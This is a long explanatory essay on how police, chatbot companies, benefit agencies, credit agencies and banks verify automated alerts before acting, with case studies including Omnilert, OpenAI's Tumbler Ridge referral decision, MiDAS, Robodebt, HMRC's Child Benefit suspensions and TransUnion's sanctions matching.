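According to the inspector general's figures in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% warranted notifying police. Together, these figures mean that fewer than four in every 10,000 initial flags led staff to notify police properly. An armed response to every alert would almost always have been wrong. Still, some of the alerts that didn't warrant police showed replica weapons or objects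 that deserved a closer look, so the lawsuit goes too far in describing more than 99% of the alerts as false positives.

Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it sends people anything that might be a firearm because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". By the cost threshold, that justifies having somebody look at the picture, but not sending armed officers. The software also misses guns. It was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a student shot and killed a classmate, and it raised no alarm. According to a lawsuit described in NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, a school spokesman said the gunman was not close enough to a camera. Human review cannot catch guns the software misses, because reviewers see only what it flags.

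### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Chatbot companies face the opposite complaint when they decide not to pass an alert to the police. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but told no one outside the company.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, explained in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence why the company did not refer the case to police. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. People at the company then considered whether the user had broken its rules and whether to alert police. They banned the account but made no referral because they found no "credible and imminent planning". The Logic, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the messages referred to gun violence and that employees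 discussed alerting the police.

This process meets most of what a rule against acting on a single alert would require. A person reviewed the flag, could refuse to act on it, and applied a high threshold for referring the user to the police. But the company could see only what the user typed. It could not find out whether the user owned a gun or had frightened relatives, while the police might have been able to. The high threshold therefore kept the alert from the police, who were best placed to corroborate it.

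OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users to police. Reviewers can now refer a user who has not discussed the target, method and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it found it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police published the shooter's name.

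Critics disagree about whether this is too little or too much. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to Canadian ministers, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026) cite the case as a reason to regulate chatbots. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, objects that the promises are voluntary and that OpenAI had published no plan for keeping them. JCCF (2026), a Canadian civil liberties group that opposes regulation, warns that government responses to the shooting may violate the right against unreasonable search and seizure.

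OpenAI would now refer this account, but the company knows how this case ended, so this is little evidence that the new threshold is a good one. Whether it is good depends on how many harmless people the same criteria would catch. Suppose that five of the users whom reviewers consider in a year will attack somebody. A strict threshold might refer one of them along with 50 harmless users, and a looser one might refer four along with 2,000. Under the looser threshold, police would look into 500 harmless people for each attacker. Many people would accept that if it meant a phone call or a visit, but few would accept armed raids. O'Leary's letter gives no figures for accounts flagged, reviewed or referred, so outsiders cannot tell how strict OpenAI's threshold is.

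### Sending someone to look

An urgent alert can justify sending someone to look without being strong evidence that a particular person is dangerous. A graded response treats these as separate judgements. American bomber crews responded this way in June 1980, when they prepared their engines but did not take off.

| Alert | Reasonable at once | Needs confirmation first |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen car passes a camera | Follow it, read the plate, and compare the state and type of vehicle with the record | Ordering the occupants out at gunpoint |
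| Microphones detect a gunshot | Go to the place and look for victims, witnesses and cartridge cases | Stopping or searching whoever is nearby |
| A school camera flags a gun | Look at the image, call the safety office and watch the person from a distance | Handcuffing and searching a student |
| A chatbot company refers a user | Check police records and speak to the person or their family | Arresting the user or searching the home |

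Police have good reason to object to waiting, because an officer who approaches an armed student with a holstered weapon may be shot, and other students may die if the officer hesitates. This objection is decisive when an officer can see a weapon or hear gunfire. It is much weaker when the only evidence of a weapon is an image that the officer could check on the way. In the Aurora case, nothing in the officers' information about a stolen motorcycle suggested that a car full of children was armed.

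Even a mild response can do harm. Officers investigating a false gunshot alert are not answering other calls, and a police visit can frighten an innocent chatbot user or discourage others from discussing violent thoughts with anyone. Sending armed officers is also always riskier than sending a letter, because they may misread what they find, as they did with the boy and the fireworks in Chicago.

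Dispatchers can reduce that risk by telling officers where a report came from and whether anyone has checked it. For example, a dispatcher could say "A camera flagged a possible gun, and school staff have cancelled the alert" instead of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The fuller message takes a few seconds longer to say.

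## What must be verified before a fraud flag stops a public benefit?

Benefit agencies find many overpayments by *computer matching*, in which a computer compares two sets of records to find people whose entries conflict or overlap. One file may list a man as receiving income support while another lists wages paid to someone with the same identity number. He may be committing fraud, but he may also have left the job before he claimed, or a clerk may have mistyped the number. An agency can usually stop a payment without asking a judge, so claimants depend on the checks its staff must make first.

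### The American rule of 1988

The US federal government began large-scale matching in 1977, when it compared its payroll with lists of people on welfare. Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988. Ortiz (2022), in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, quotes a House committee's view that nobody should lose a benefit simply because a match produced their name as a "raw hit".

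The central provision, section 552a(p) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, applies when an agency wants to suspend, end, reduce or finally refuse a federal benefit because of a match. The agency must first verify the information independently. It must also tell the person what it found and how to contest it, then wait for the reply period to end, which is 30 days unless the benefit's own rules set a different period. The agency can act sooner if waiting might endanger public health or safety.

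Unlike many police policies on corroboration, the Act explains what verification involves. The agency has to investigate and confirm the specific facts behind its action. If a match concerns money, those facts include the amount, whether the person could use it, and when they had it. A woman whose name is on her mother's savings account may have no right to spend the money, and a man whose wages appear in this year's tax file may have earned them before he lost his job. A second file that repeats the same annual total would not show whether she can spend the money or when he earned his wages.

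Each agency that takes part in matching has a Data Integrity Board of senior officials. Since 1990, the Act has allowed this board to waive verification, but only if the data are limited to identifying a person and stating how much another agency pays them under a federal benefit programme. The board must also have a "high degree of confidence" that the data are accurate.

The Social Security Administration's *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997), a set of instructions for staff, applies this waiver to matches with three agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs. If their data need no further work, the computer adjusts the recipient's payment and produces the notice. One signal is enough here because the department is the best source on what it pays a veteran. The notice still gives the recipient a chance to point out that the record belongs to somebody else.

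The weak point is the phrase "high degree of confidence". Congress told the White House budget office to issue guidance on the waiver, but Ortiz found that the office had proposed guidance in 1991 and never finalized it. Each board is therefore left to judge for itself how good the data must be.

The Act enforces the rule partly by requiring the agency that supplies the records to stop sharing them if it has reason to believe the recipient is not verifying matches or giving people notice.

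### Matches outside the Act

Many matches are exempt from these duties. An agency can generally compare two of its own files without following them, unless it plans to act against federal employees. Social Security staff therefore do not have to follow the Act's verification rule when they compare a benefit claim with the agency's own earnings records. The definition also excludes many tax matches and matches by criminal investigators who are already gathering evidence against a named person.

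Other exemptions cover the work in which false accusations are most likely. Since 2016, inspectors general, who audit federal agencies and investigate fraud, have been able to run matches outside the Act. The health department can also do this when it looks for fraud, waste or abuse. Other laws may still require these bodies to check their results, but Ortiz notes that nobody is responsible for evaluating the effects of exempt matching, and little is known about how much of it there is. The Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents.

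Federal agencies have been under pressure to share more data since 2025. On 20 March that year, President Trump signed an executive order directing them to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records and to obtain data from state programmes that receive federal money. In June, the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, his cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued.

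Neither step repealed the verification rule, which limits what an agency may do with a match. But an agency ordered to share its records is less likely to withhold them from a recipient that has been careless. More sharing also gives agencies more matches to check.

### Michigan: from a mismatch to a finding of fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to look for people it had overpaid. The software compared what claimants reported with what employers reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported theirs for much shorter periods. According to claimants who later sued, the software spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks.

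Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. The software spreads her wages evenly over the quarter, at $500 a week, and so finds $500 of unreported income in each of the eight weeks when she earned nothing. Her employer's report and her own are both correct, and only the averaging makes them appear to conflict.

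In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described what happened next, taking the claimants' allegations as true. The MiDAS software sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had given false information on purpose, and allowed ten days for a reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer claimed benefits. If no reply came, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. The state could then demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

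Even a real overpayment does not establish fraud, which requires intent. Wage records contain nothing about what a claimant knew or meant, but MiDAS treated a mismatch between two records as proof of intent.

Michigan reviewed its fraud findings after federal officials raised concerns. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives earlier results for 22,427 cases, of which 20,965 turned out not to be fraud. According to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, the automated system had decided these cases. The final results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

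| Fraud findings under review | Cases | Share the state reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review: decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review: started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 44% is comparable with the 85%, because both come from the final review. The 93% that people often compare with the 44% comes from an earlier review. If the final review included those earlier cases, the state reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-only findings, so the first batch had an unusually high reversal rate. Together, the final figures imply about 44,000 reversals out of 62,784, which agrees with the 70% in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

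According to the state, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the state found that the quarterly wages had not been earned in the weeks of the claim. MiDAS was therefore better at detecting overpayments than the 85% suggests, though very poor at detecting fraud.

The state did not owe a refund in every reversed case, because in many of them it had never collected the penalty. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim update from that May, put the share of reversed cases with a refund due at 13%. By August the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

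Investigators may have reduced errors, because they can phone an employer or ask a claimant what happened. But they can't be assumed to have halved the error rate, because cases were not assigned to them at random. If the computer tended to refer cases in which the claimant had replied, or in which the sums were larger, those cases might have contained more real fraud from the start. The agency also reviewed its own work, and investigators tend to leave fuller files, which could make their findings easier to defend in a review whether or not they were right.

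The state later withdrew 44% of the fraud findings that investigators had handled and claimants had not appealed, which is also bad in its own right. An investigator who starts with a file labelled as fraud and finds a real overpayment may not look for separate evidence of intent.

Appeals corrected few of these mistakes. Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, went through an appeal, although most of the findings that claimants did not appeal were wrong. People who never saw the questionnaire may not have seen the decision either, and others may have doubted that they could win.

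The 1988 Act probably did not apply to the core of this process, because it covers matches that involve federal systems of records, and Michigan was comparing reports from employers in the state with its own claims. A state that uses federal data can be required to verify it. Ortiz describes an agreement that gives state unemployment agencies access to a national register of new hires on condition that they verify the information before reducing or stopping a benefit. In October 2015 the US Department of Labor reminded states that they had to verify matches themselves before acting on them.

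Michigan has since changed its law so that the state can no longer find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee or agent must examine the facts and independently decide that the person broke the rules on purpose. This is stricter than requiring someone to approve the computer's finding, because the reviewer must determine intent, which the computer could not establish.

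Compensation took longer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for violations of their right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

### Australia: an average as the only evidence

The Australian government made the same mistake with annual income instead of quarterly income. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, piloted in 2015 and expanded in 2016, its welfare agency compared the income people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the tax office's figure was higher, the agency asked the person to explain the difference. If the person did not provide enough information, the agency divided the tax office's figure evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year, and calculated a debt from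 the result, even though entitlement depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

If a student earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six, averaging the income over the year would make it appear that they earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The debt could be entirely false even if the tax office's figure was accurate. A more accurate match would not have helped, because the annual total did not show the fortnightly earnings that the agency needed.

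Agency staff had previously done much of this work themselves, commonly asking an employer for pay records before they raised a debt. Under Robodebt, claimants had to find old payslips or bank statements, sometimes for jobs they had left more than five years earlier. Shifting this work to claimants made it possible to send thousands of letters a week and was the source of the expected savings.

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income did not fit the legislation. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. He could cancel only the debt under appeal, not the thousands of others based on the same calculation. The department neither appealed the ruling nor changed its practice.

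The government conceded the point only in November 2019, when the Federal Court declared by consent that a debt calculated this way against Deanna Amato was unlawful. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

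A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called the Robodebt scheme "neither fair nor legal" and heard from the families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. Its findings apply to human review as well as software, because ministers and senior officials had repeated chances to stop the scheme, and several had, or could have obtained, advice that it was unlawful.

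The case against averaging income holds even though some people who received a Robodebt notice had been overpaid, because the agency could have established those debts with payslips. Section 552a(p) would have required confirmation of when a person had the income, a step that both MiDAS and Robodebt replaced with an assumption.

### Britain: suspended over a flight

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents must generally live in the UK to receive it, but some keep claiming after they emigrate. To find them, HMRC arranged for the Home Office, which controls the borders, to check Child Benefit claimants against airline records. The check flagged people who seemed to have left the UK for at least 12 weeks.

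The airline records showed who intended to travel, whether or not they boarded. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without* describes a family who booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023, cancelled because of serious illness, and received a letter about it two years later. The data also covered only flights, so somebody who flew out and returned by ferry appeared never to have come back. The Home Office had told HMRC that the data alone could not establish where anybody lived.

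HMRC initially acted on that advice. In a 2024 pilot, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the person was still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. Payroll records are independent of the travel data, but they can only clear people, because a parent who is self-employed or looks after children full time won't appear in them even if they live in the UK.

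When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, the experienced staff were not available, so it used temporary staff. A workshop of operational, policy and analytical staff decided that the payroll check was too difficult for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole. The Home Office match also began to cover five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only afterwards.

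By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 families. It stopped the money when it opened each enquiry, so many parents learned of the suspicion and the lost income from the same letter. HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families, but for trips to most European countries it sent parents 14 pages with more than 70 questions.

HMRC told the auditors that its staff, rather than software, suspended these payments, following guidance, so a rule requiring a human decision would have changed little. The staff had only the travel match and a few basic checks, such as whether the claimant had died, and could not have learned from these that a family had come home by ferry.

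Estimates of how many suspensions were wrong have changed several times. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* gives a provisional figure that HMRC has since withdrawn. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), HMRC corrected its data in March 2026. In the latest count, which HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gave in a letter to MPs, about 14,400 families had proved eligible and 9,300 ineligible by 27 July, with some 100 cases open. About 61% of the suspensions were therefore wrong.

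The National Audit Office's press summary, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives a much lower figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants. This figure probably leaves out the families whom HMRC cleared through payroll records, because subtracting them from the auditors' total gives about 8,700.

Even the latest count is imperfect. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so some of the 9,300 may have been eligible parents who missed the letter or could not collect the evidence. But HMRC later let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some ineligible people may have been counted as eligible.

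The match was usually wrong in Northern Ireland, where residents often fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and then cross a land border that has no routine passport checks. Of the 826 families there who received enquiries, 744 (90%) were eligible.

### What checking tax records first would have changed

At the end of October, after a surge in calls from parents and questions from MPs, HMRC stopped opening enquiries and ran a simpler payroll check on the families it had already suspended. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments. If HMRC had run that check before suspending payments, and everything else had stayed the same, wrongful suspensions would have fallen from about 14,400 to 9,100, and the share of suspensions that were correct would have risen from 39% to about 51%. Some of the families whose payments were restored may not have been eligible, because the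 simpler check was less thorough than the one in the pilot.

The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports that MPs on the Treasury committee called the decision to drop the check part of a "cavalier" approach. The criticism is fair, but dropping the check explains only about a third of the wrongful suspensions. The pilot included the full check, and roughly 1,400 of the families it suspended (39%) were still eligible. HMRC regarded the pilot as a success because its other Child Benefit enquiries were right only half the time.

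The larger fault was to stop the money before asking. HMRC has now changed this too.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, August to October 2025 | Since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries | 3,656 | 23,794 | almost 4,100 by 27 July |
| When staff check payroll records | Before the enquiry | After suspension, once problems emerged | Before the enquiry |
| When payments can stop | At once | At once | After the family has had a month to reply |
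| Share of closed enquiries in which the family was ineligible | 61% | 39% | almost half |

HMRC has also added ferry and rail data, and it now leaves out Northern Irish claimants who travel to Ireland. The last figure in the table is provisional because HMRC had closed only about 650 of the new enquiries. In the first rollout, the share found ineligible rose from 8% in December to 41% in February because eligible families tended to settle their cases sooner.

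Giving notice costs HMRC relatively little. Child Benefit for one child is £27.05 a week, so waiting a month costs about £117 if the family has emigrated, and HMRC can try to recover the money. If the family has not emigrated, the delay saves them from going a month without £117 that they may need for food. Both sums are larger for families with more children. The delay would be harder to justify for a benefit of thousands of pounds a month, or if most of the people flagged were organised criminals who would disappear with the money.

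Verification still costs money. HMRC estimated that the first rollout saved £60 million, and in September 2026 Marks told MPs that he expected the scheme to save less over five years than the £350 million first forecast. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants. Neither the savings nor the compensation includes what the other families lost through wrongful suspensions, so comparing the two would make careless suspension look financially worthwhile.

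### Bank data under the 2025 Act

Britain has since given another department, the Department for Work and Pensions, a much larger source of alerts. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, which became law that December, lets the department require banks to search for accounts that receive certain benefits and seem to break the eligibility rules. The power initially covers Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and two others. For example, a bank might report that a Universal Credit claimant has more than the £16,000 savings limit.

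Under the Act, banks can identify the account holder and say which rule the account seems to break, but they may not hand over details of transactions. A code of practice governs the power, and an independent person must review its use and report each year. Ministers told Parliament that the bank's information would not by itself show wrongdoing, and that an official would examine a case before any decision about a benefit.

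Limiting the data protects privacy, but it also makes each alert harder to interpret. A balance of £20,000 may include a relative's money or a compensation payment that does not count under the benefit rules. The bank's report will not show this, so the official has to ask. The American Act deals with the same problem by requiring the agency to confirm that the person had access to the asset for their own use.

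The British Act has separate safeguards for collecting debts. Before the department takes money directly from an account, it must examine bank statements to see what the person can afford, give notice, and allow time for objections. The person can ask for a review and then appeal to a tribunal. These rules help somebody who cannot afford to repay, but they give less protection to somebody who never owed the money, unless that person notices the mistake and contests it.

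None of the safeguards on bank data would have prevented the Child Benefit suspensions. HMRC obtained the travel records under an older law, the Digital Economy Act 2017. The board that oversees such sharing had approved the use of the data, but its remit did not include detailed oversight of what HMRC did with a match.

### Who has to find the evidence

All these systems gave claimants some chance to respond. They differed in how much the agency had to establish first and in what it did if a claimant didn't respond.

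| System | What the agency checked before acting | What happened if the claimant did not reply |
|---|---|---|
| US Act of 1988 | The amount, the person's access to it and the period | The agency could act, but only on information it had verified |
| MiDAS, when the computer decided | The discrepancy between two reports | The software recorded fraud |
| Robodebt | The difference between annual and reported income | The agency calculated a debt from an average |
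| Child Benefit, first rollout | The travel match and a few basic facts | HMRC ended the benefit |
| Child Benefit since March 2026 | Payroll records as well | HMRC can suspend payments after a month |

Agencies have good reason to ask the claimant for some of the evidence, because a mother knows where her family lives and a tax office can only infer it. HMRC argued that questioning the families it had flagged was less burdensome than asking all 6.9 million to confirm their eligibility regularly. Even under the American rule, the Social Security Administration tells its staff to try to verify a match with the recipient, and recipients who refuse to answer can eventually have their benefits suspended under other rules.

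How much an agency can infer from a failure to reply depends on whether its letters reach people. Suppose it writes to 100 people, of whom 40 are ineligible, and 36 of those 40 do not reply. If only 6 of the 60 eligible people fail to reply, 36 of the 42 people who did not reply are ineligible, or 86%. If the letters go to accounts that people no longer open, and 30 eligible people fail to reply, the share falls to 55%. An agency that treats not replying as an admission will then be wrong about 30 people instead of 6, and nothing in an individual file will show whether the person is one of them.

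An agency can improve those odds by sending a second letter or phoning, which HMRC began to do when it restarted the scheme. It can also check the records it already holds before contacting anyone. HMRC had payroll data while it was asking parents for school letters, bank statements and a summary from their doctor.

The burden is heaviest when the question is about the distant past. A parent can usually show where she lives now, but a former student asked under Robodebt about casual shifts from years earlier might have thrown away the payslips, and the employer might have closed. The agency, unlike the student, had legal powers to demand records from employers and banks.

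## What must banks and credit agencies check before acting on a match?

In Michigan and Australia, the records usually belonged to the right person, but officials drew the wrong conclusions from them. Credit agencies sell lenders, landlords and employers reports on people's debts and payments. Some have made the more basic mistake of matching people to damaging records by name alone.

### Sergio Ramirez and the sanctions list

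The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others that American businesses may not deal with. TransUnion, one of the largest credit agencies, sold lenders a service that checked customers against it. According to JD Supra, the service compared only first and last names, which produced "many false positives". If both names matched, the credit report described the customer as a "potential match".

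Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in 2011. SCOTUSblog reports that the dealership's credit check wrongly suggested he was on the list. The dealership would not sell to him, so his wife bought the car in her own name.

TransUnion could have compared dates of birth, which OFAC's list gives for many entries. Suppose 500 American adults share a name with somebody on the list, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 22,000 days. The expected number who also share that person's date of birth is 500 / 22,000, or about 0.02, so this comparison would usually clear all 500. OFAC instructs businesses to compare a customer with the whole entry, including address and nationality, before treating a name as a match.

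A broad initial search can make sense, because foreign names have several English spellings and a sanctioned person may lie about their age. But TransUnion passed the unchecked result to a car dealer, who risked a heavy penalty for selling to a sanctioned person and only one lost sale for turning an innocent one away. The label "potential match", like "investigative lead" on a face match, suggested further checking but did not require it.

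Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". He represented a class of 8,185 people, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021). In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of them could not claim damages in federal court. Greenberg Traurig's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing* (2021) explains that TransUnion had flagged 6,332 of them only in its internal files, which the majority did not count as a concrete harm. The other 1,853, whose reports had reached businesses, could sue. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was not literally false, but the Court held that a misleading label was harmful enough.

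The Court did not approve of name-only matching. It assumed that TransUnion had broken the law and decided only who could sue over it.

### The 2021 opinion and what remains of it

In November 2021, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) advised in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* that a credit agency which matches records to people by name alone is not using reasonable procedures, whether the names are identical or only similar. It warned that the resulting errors would probably affect Hispanic, Asian and Black people more, because surnames vary less in those groups.

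The CFPB withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the Act did not change. The CFPB's *Statement Regarding the Advisory Opinion to Curb False Identity Matching* had described the opinion as "not a novel interpretation", since courts had already ruled against name-only matching. In 2010, for example, a federal appeal court upheld a verdict against TransUnion for linking Sandra Cortez to a Colombian on the sanctions list who was 27 years younger.

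An agency that went back to matching by name alone would therefore still risk owing damages to people whose reports had reached a business. Prevention has weakened, however, because the regulator no longer has a published position against the practice, and after *Ramirez* people an agency has mislabelled generally cannot seek damages in federal court until someone else sees the label. The American statute focuses on whether a report is accurate, while EU law also restricts some decisions based on automated credit scores.

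### From an alert to a report

Banks screen names too, but most of their alerts concern transactions. Suppose a customer deposits $9,500 in cash four times in ten days. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals often split deposits to stay below that limit, so the bank's software raises an alert.

An analyst then looks at the account's history and at what the customer told the bank about their work. If the account belongs to a restaurant that has always deposited its takings this way, the analyst closes the alert and records why. If it belongs to a student with no declared income, the analyst opens a case. A more experienced investigator examines related accounts and public records, and may ask the customer for invoices. The bank then decides whether to send the government a suspicious activity report and whether to restrict or close the account.

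Filing a suspicious activity report requires much less evidence than prosecuting someone. An American bank must file a report if it has reason to suspect a crime above a certain value, usually within 30 days of detecting the relevant facts. Like a police lead, the report prompts further investigation and does not in itself take anything from the customer.

The best-known figures on how many alerts lead to a report come from the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks. The 19 institutions it surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among institutions that kept track, police and other agencies followed up on a median of 4% of the reports.

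The institute wanted lighter rules, so it had an interest in showing that much of this work was wasted. Its figures also aren't a true false-positive rate, because several alerts can lead to a single report, analysts sometimes dismiss alerts about real criminals, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. Still, if a bank froze an account at every alert, most of the frozen accounts would be ones its own analysts would not think worth reporting.

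### The case for holding money first

Banks have less time to respond to payment fraud than to money laundering. A thief can move stolen money through several accounts within minutes, so a bank that waits for an analyst may be unable to recover any of it. Banks therefore let software hold some payments before anyone has looked at them.

The action threshold supports this when the hold is short. Suppose a £5,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and the bank can't recover the money if it lets a fraudulent payment through. Letting the payment go has an expected cost of £500. If holding a legitimate payment for an hour causes £10 worth of trouble, the hold has an expected cost of £9, because there is a 90% chance that the payment is legitimate. But freezing the whole account for two weeks does more harm than good if it costs an innocent customer more than about £560 in late fees,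 missed rent and distress.

According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo, from at least 2011 to October 2016 the bank typically responded to a suspicious deposit by freezing the customer's entire account and any others they held. Customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the money. The freezes affected more than a million customers.

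In a press release, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter's determination". The order, which is worded more carefully, describes a system that identified accounts "for employee review" and says the bank relied "largely" on it. A ban on fully automated freezes might therefore have changed little.

The CFPB instead required the bank to use a milder restraint when that was reasonable and would be enough to prevent further fraud. For example, if a customer with $3,000 deposits a suspicious cheque for $800, the bank can hold the $800 and leave the rest available. Under the order's terms, the requirement lapsed by December 2025 at the latest.

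### Bank of America's fraud filter

Bank of America gave its software more power. During the pandemic, the bank issued prepaid cards that 12 states used to pay unemployment benefits. When cardholders reported thefts from their accounts, staff would investigate, for example by checking where a withdrawal took place, watching footage from the cash machine or phoning the cardholder.

Reports of theft from benefit accounts surged in the summer of 2020. Criminals were also claiming benefits under stolen identities, so Bank of America had reason to suspect some of the reports. From 28 September it ran them through a filter with three indicators. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank, if a report met any one indicator, the bank concluded that no theft had occurred and, for most of the next six months, also froze the account. Somebody who reported a theft could therefore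 lose both the stolen money and the rest of their benefits.

In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require "a detailed review of specific accounts", but called this "unmanageable" given the volume. The CFPB counted about 188,000 reports that the filter had wrongly rejected. The order does not give the total number of reports the filter rejected, so an error rate can't be calculated from it.

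The bank also made its mistakes hard to correct. Its rejection letters to Californians did not mention the freeze. To regain access, customers there generally had to verify their identity with the state's unemployment agency, which had been resolving only 1% of incoming calls in August 2020. In March 2021 the bank switched from freezing accounts to blocking cards. The filter was no more accurate, but customers could now lift a block by verifying their identity with the bank itself.

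The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. It paid two regulators $225 million in fines, according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. The order bars it from freezing these accounts "solely based on the results of an automated fraud filter". This ban on acting on a single signal has the same weakness as those in police policies. When the bank investigates a reported theft, however, a stricter rule requires it to consider all relevant information, including its own records.

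### Britain's four-day delay

British law lets banks delay payments that fraudsters may have deceived customers into making. A bank must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, it has been able to wait until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by somebody other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day after the order.

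The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, explains in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that suspicion needs "an objective factual foundation", though the bank need not know that a fraud has occurred. An unusual payment is only a reason to inquire, because even people with steady habits sometimes make unusual purchases, such as a car. The FCA drafted a list of risk factors but dropped it, partly because firms feared it would encourage banks to delay any payment with one of those factors.

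The bank can use the delay only to contact the payer, the police or other firms involved, and must send the payment as soon as it establishes that it should. It must tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it by the end of the next business day, unless this would be unlawful or its inquiries lead it to suspect the payer too.

Neither the test nor the guidance requires a second signal before the delay begins, and further evidence comes during the delay. Banks may consider their software's assessments, but the guidance does not specify whether a high score alone could be enough.

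Independent evidence can be hard to get. If a criminal has taken over the account, a call to its owner will expose the fraud. But a customer who believes in a fake investment will confirm the payment, just as a customer making a real investment would. The bank that holds the receiving account may know more, for example that the account is a week old and has already taken money from several strangers. The FCA encourages the two banks to share such information but does not require it, and some firms told the regulator that they had no shared system for doing so.

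Banks also have a financial reason to delay too many payments. Since October 2024 they have generally had to reimburse victims of these frauds, up to £85,000 per claim. If they delay a genuine payment, they owe the customer only the interest and charges that directly result, not wider losses such as a missed investment. The time limit and the duty to give reasons partly offset this incentive. The power to delay is also optional, as Evans and Patel explain in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024), so a bank that finds too little evidence can make the payment.

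### When the harsher action needs less evidence

In Britain, the law often requires less evidence for a long freeze or a closed account than for a four-day delay.

If a bank suspects that money in an account comes from crime, it risks committing an offence by moving it. An English appeal court held in 2006 that suspicion here means only a possibility that is "more than fanciful". The bank can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to move the money. Telling the customer may also be a crime, known as tipping off, if it could harm an investigation. A bank usually needs no suspicion to close an account, because its contract lets it do so after giving notice.

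| Action in Britain | Evidence the bank needs | How long it lasts | Reasons for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying an outgoing payment | Reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody else has defrauded the payer | Until the end of the fourth business day, at most | Yes, with narrow exceptions |
| Holding money that may come from crime | A suspicion that is more than fanciful | Seven working days for the agency to decide, 31 more days if it refuses consent, and longer if a court agrees | Often none |
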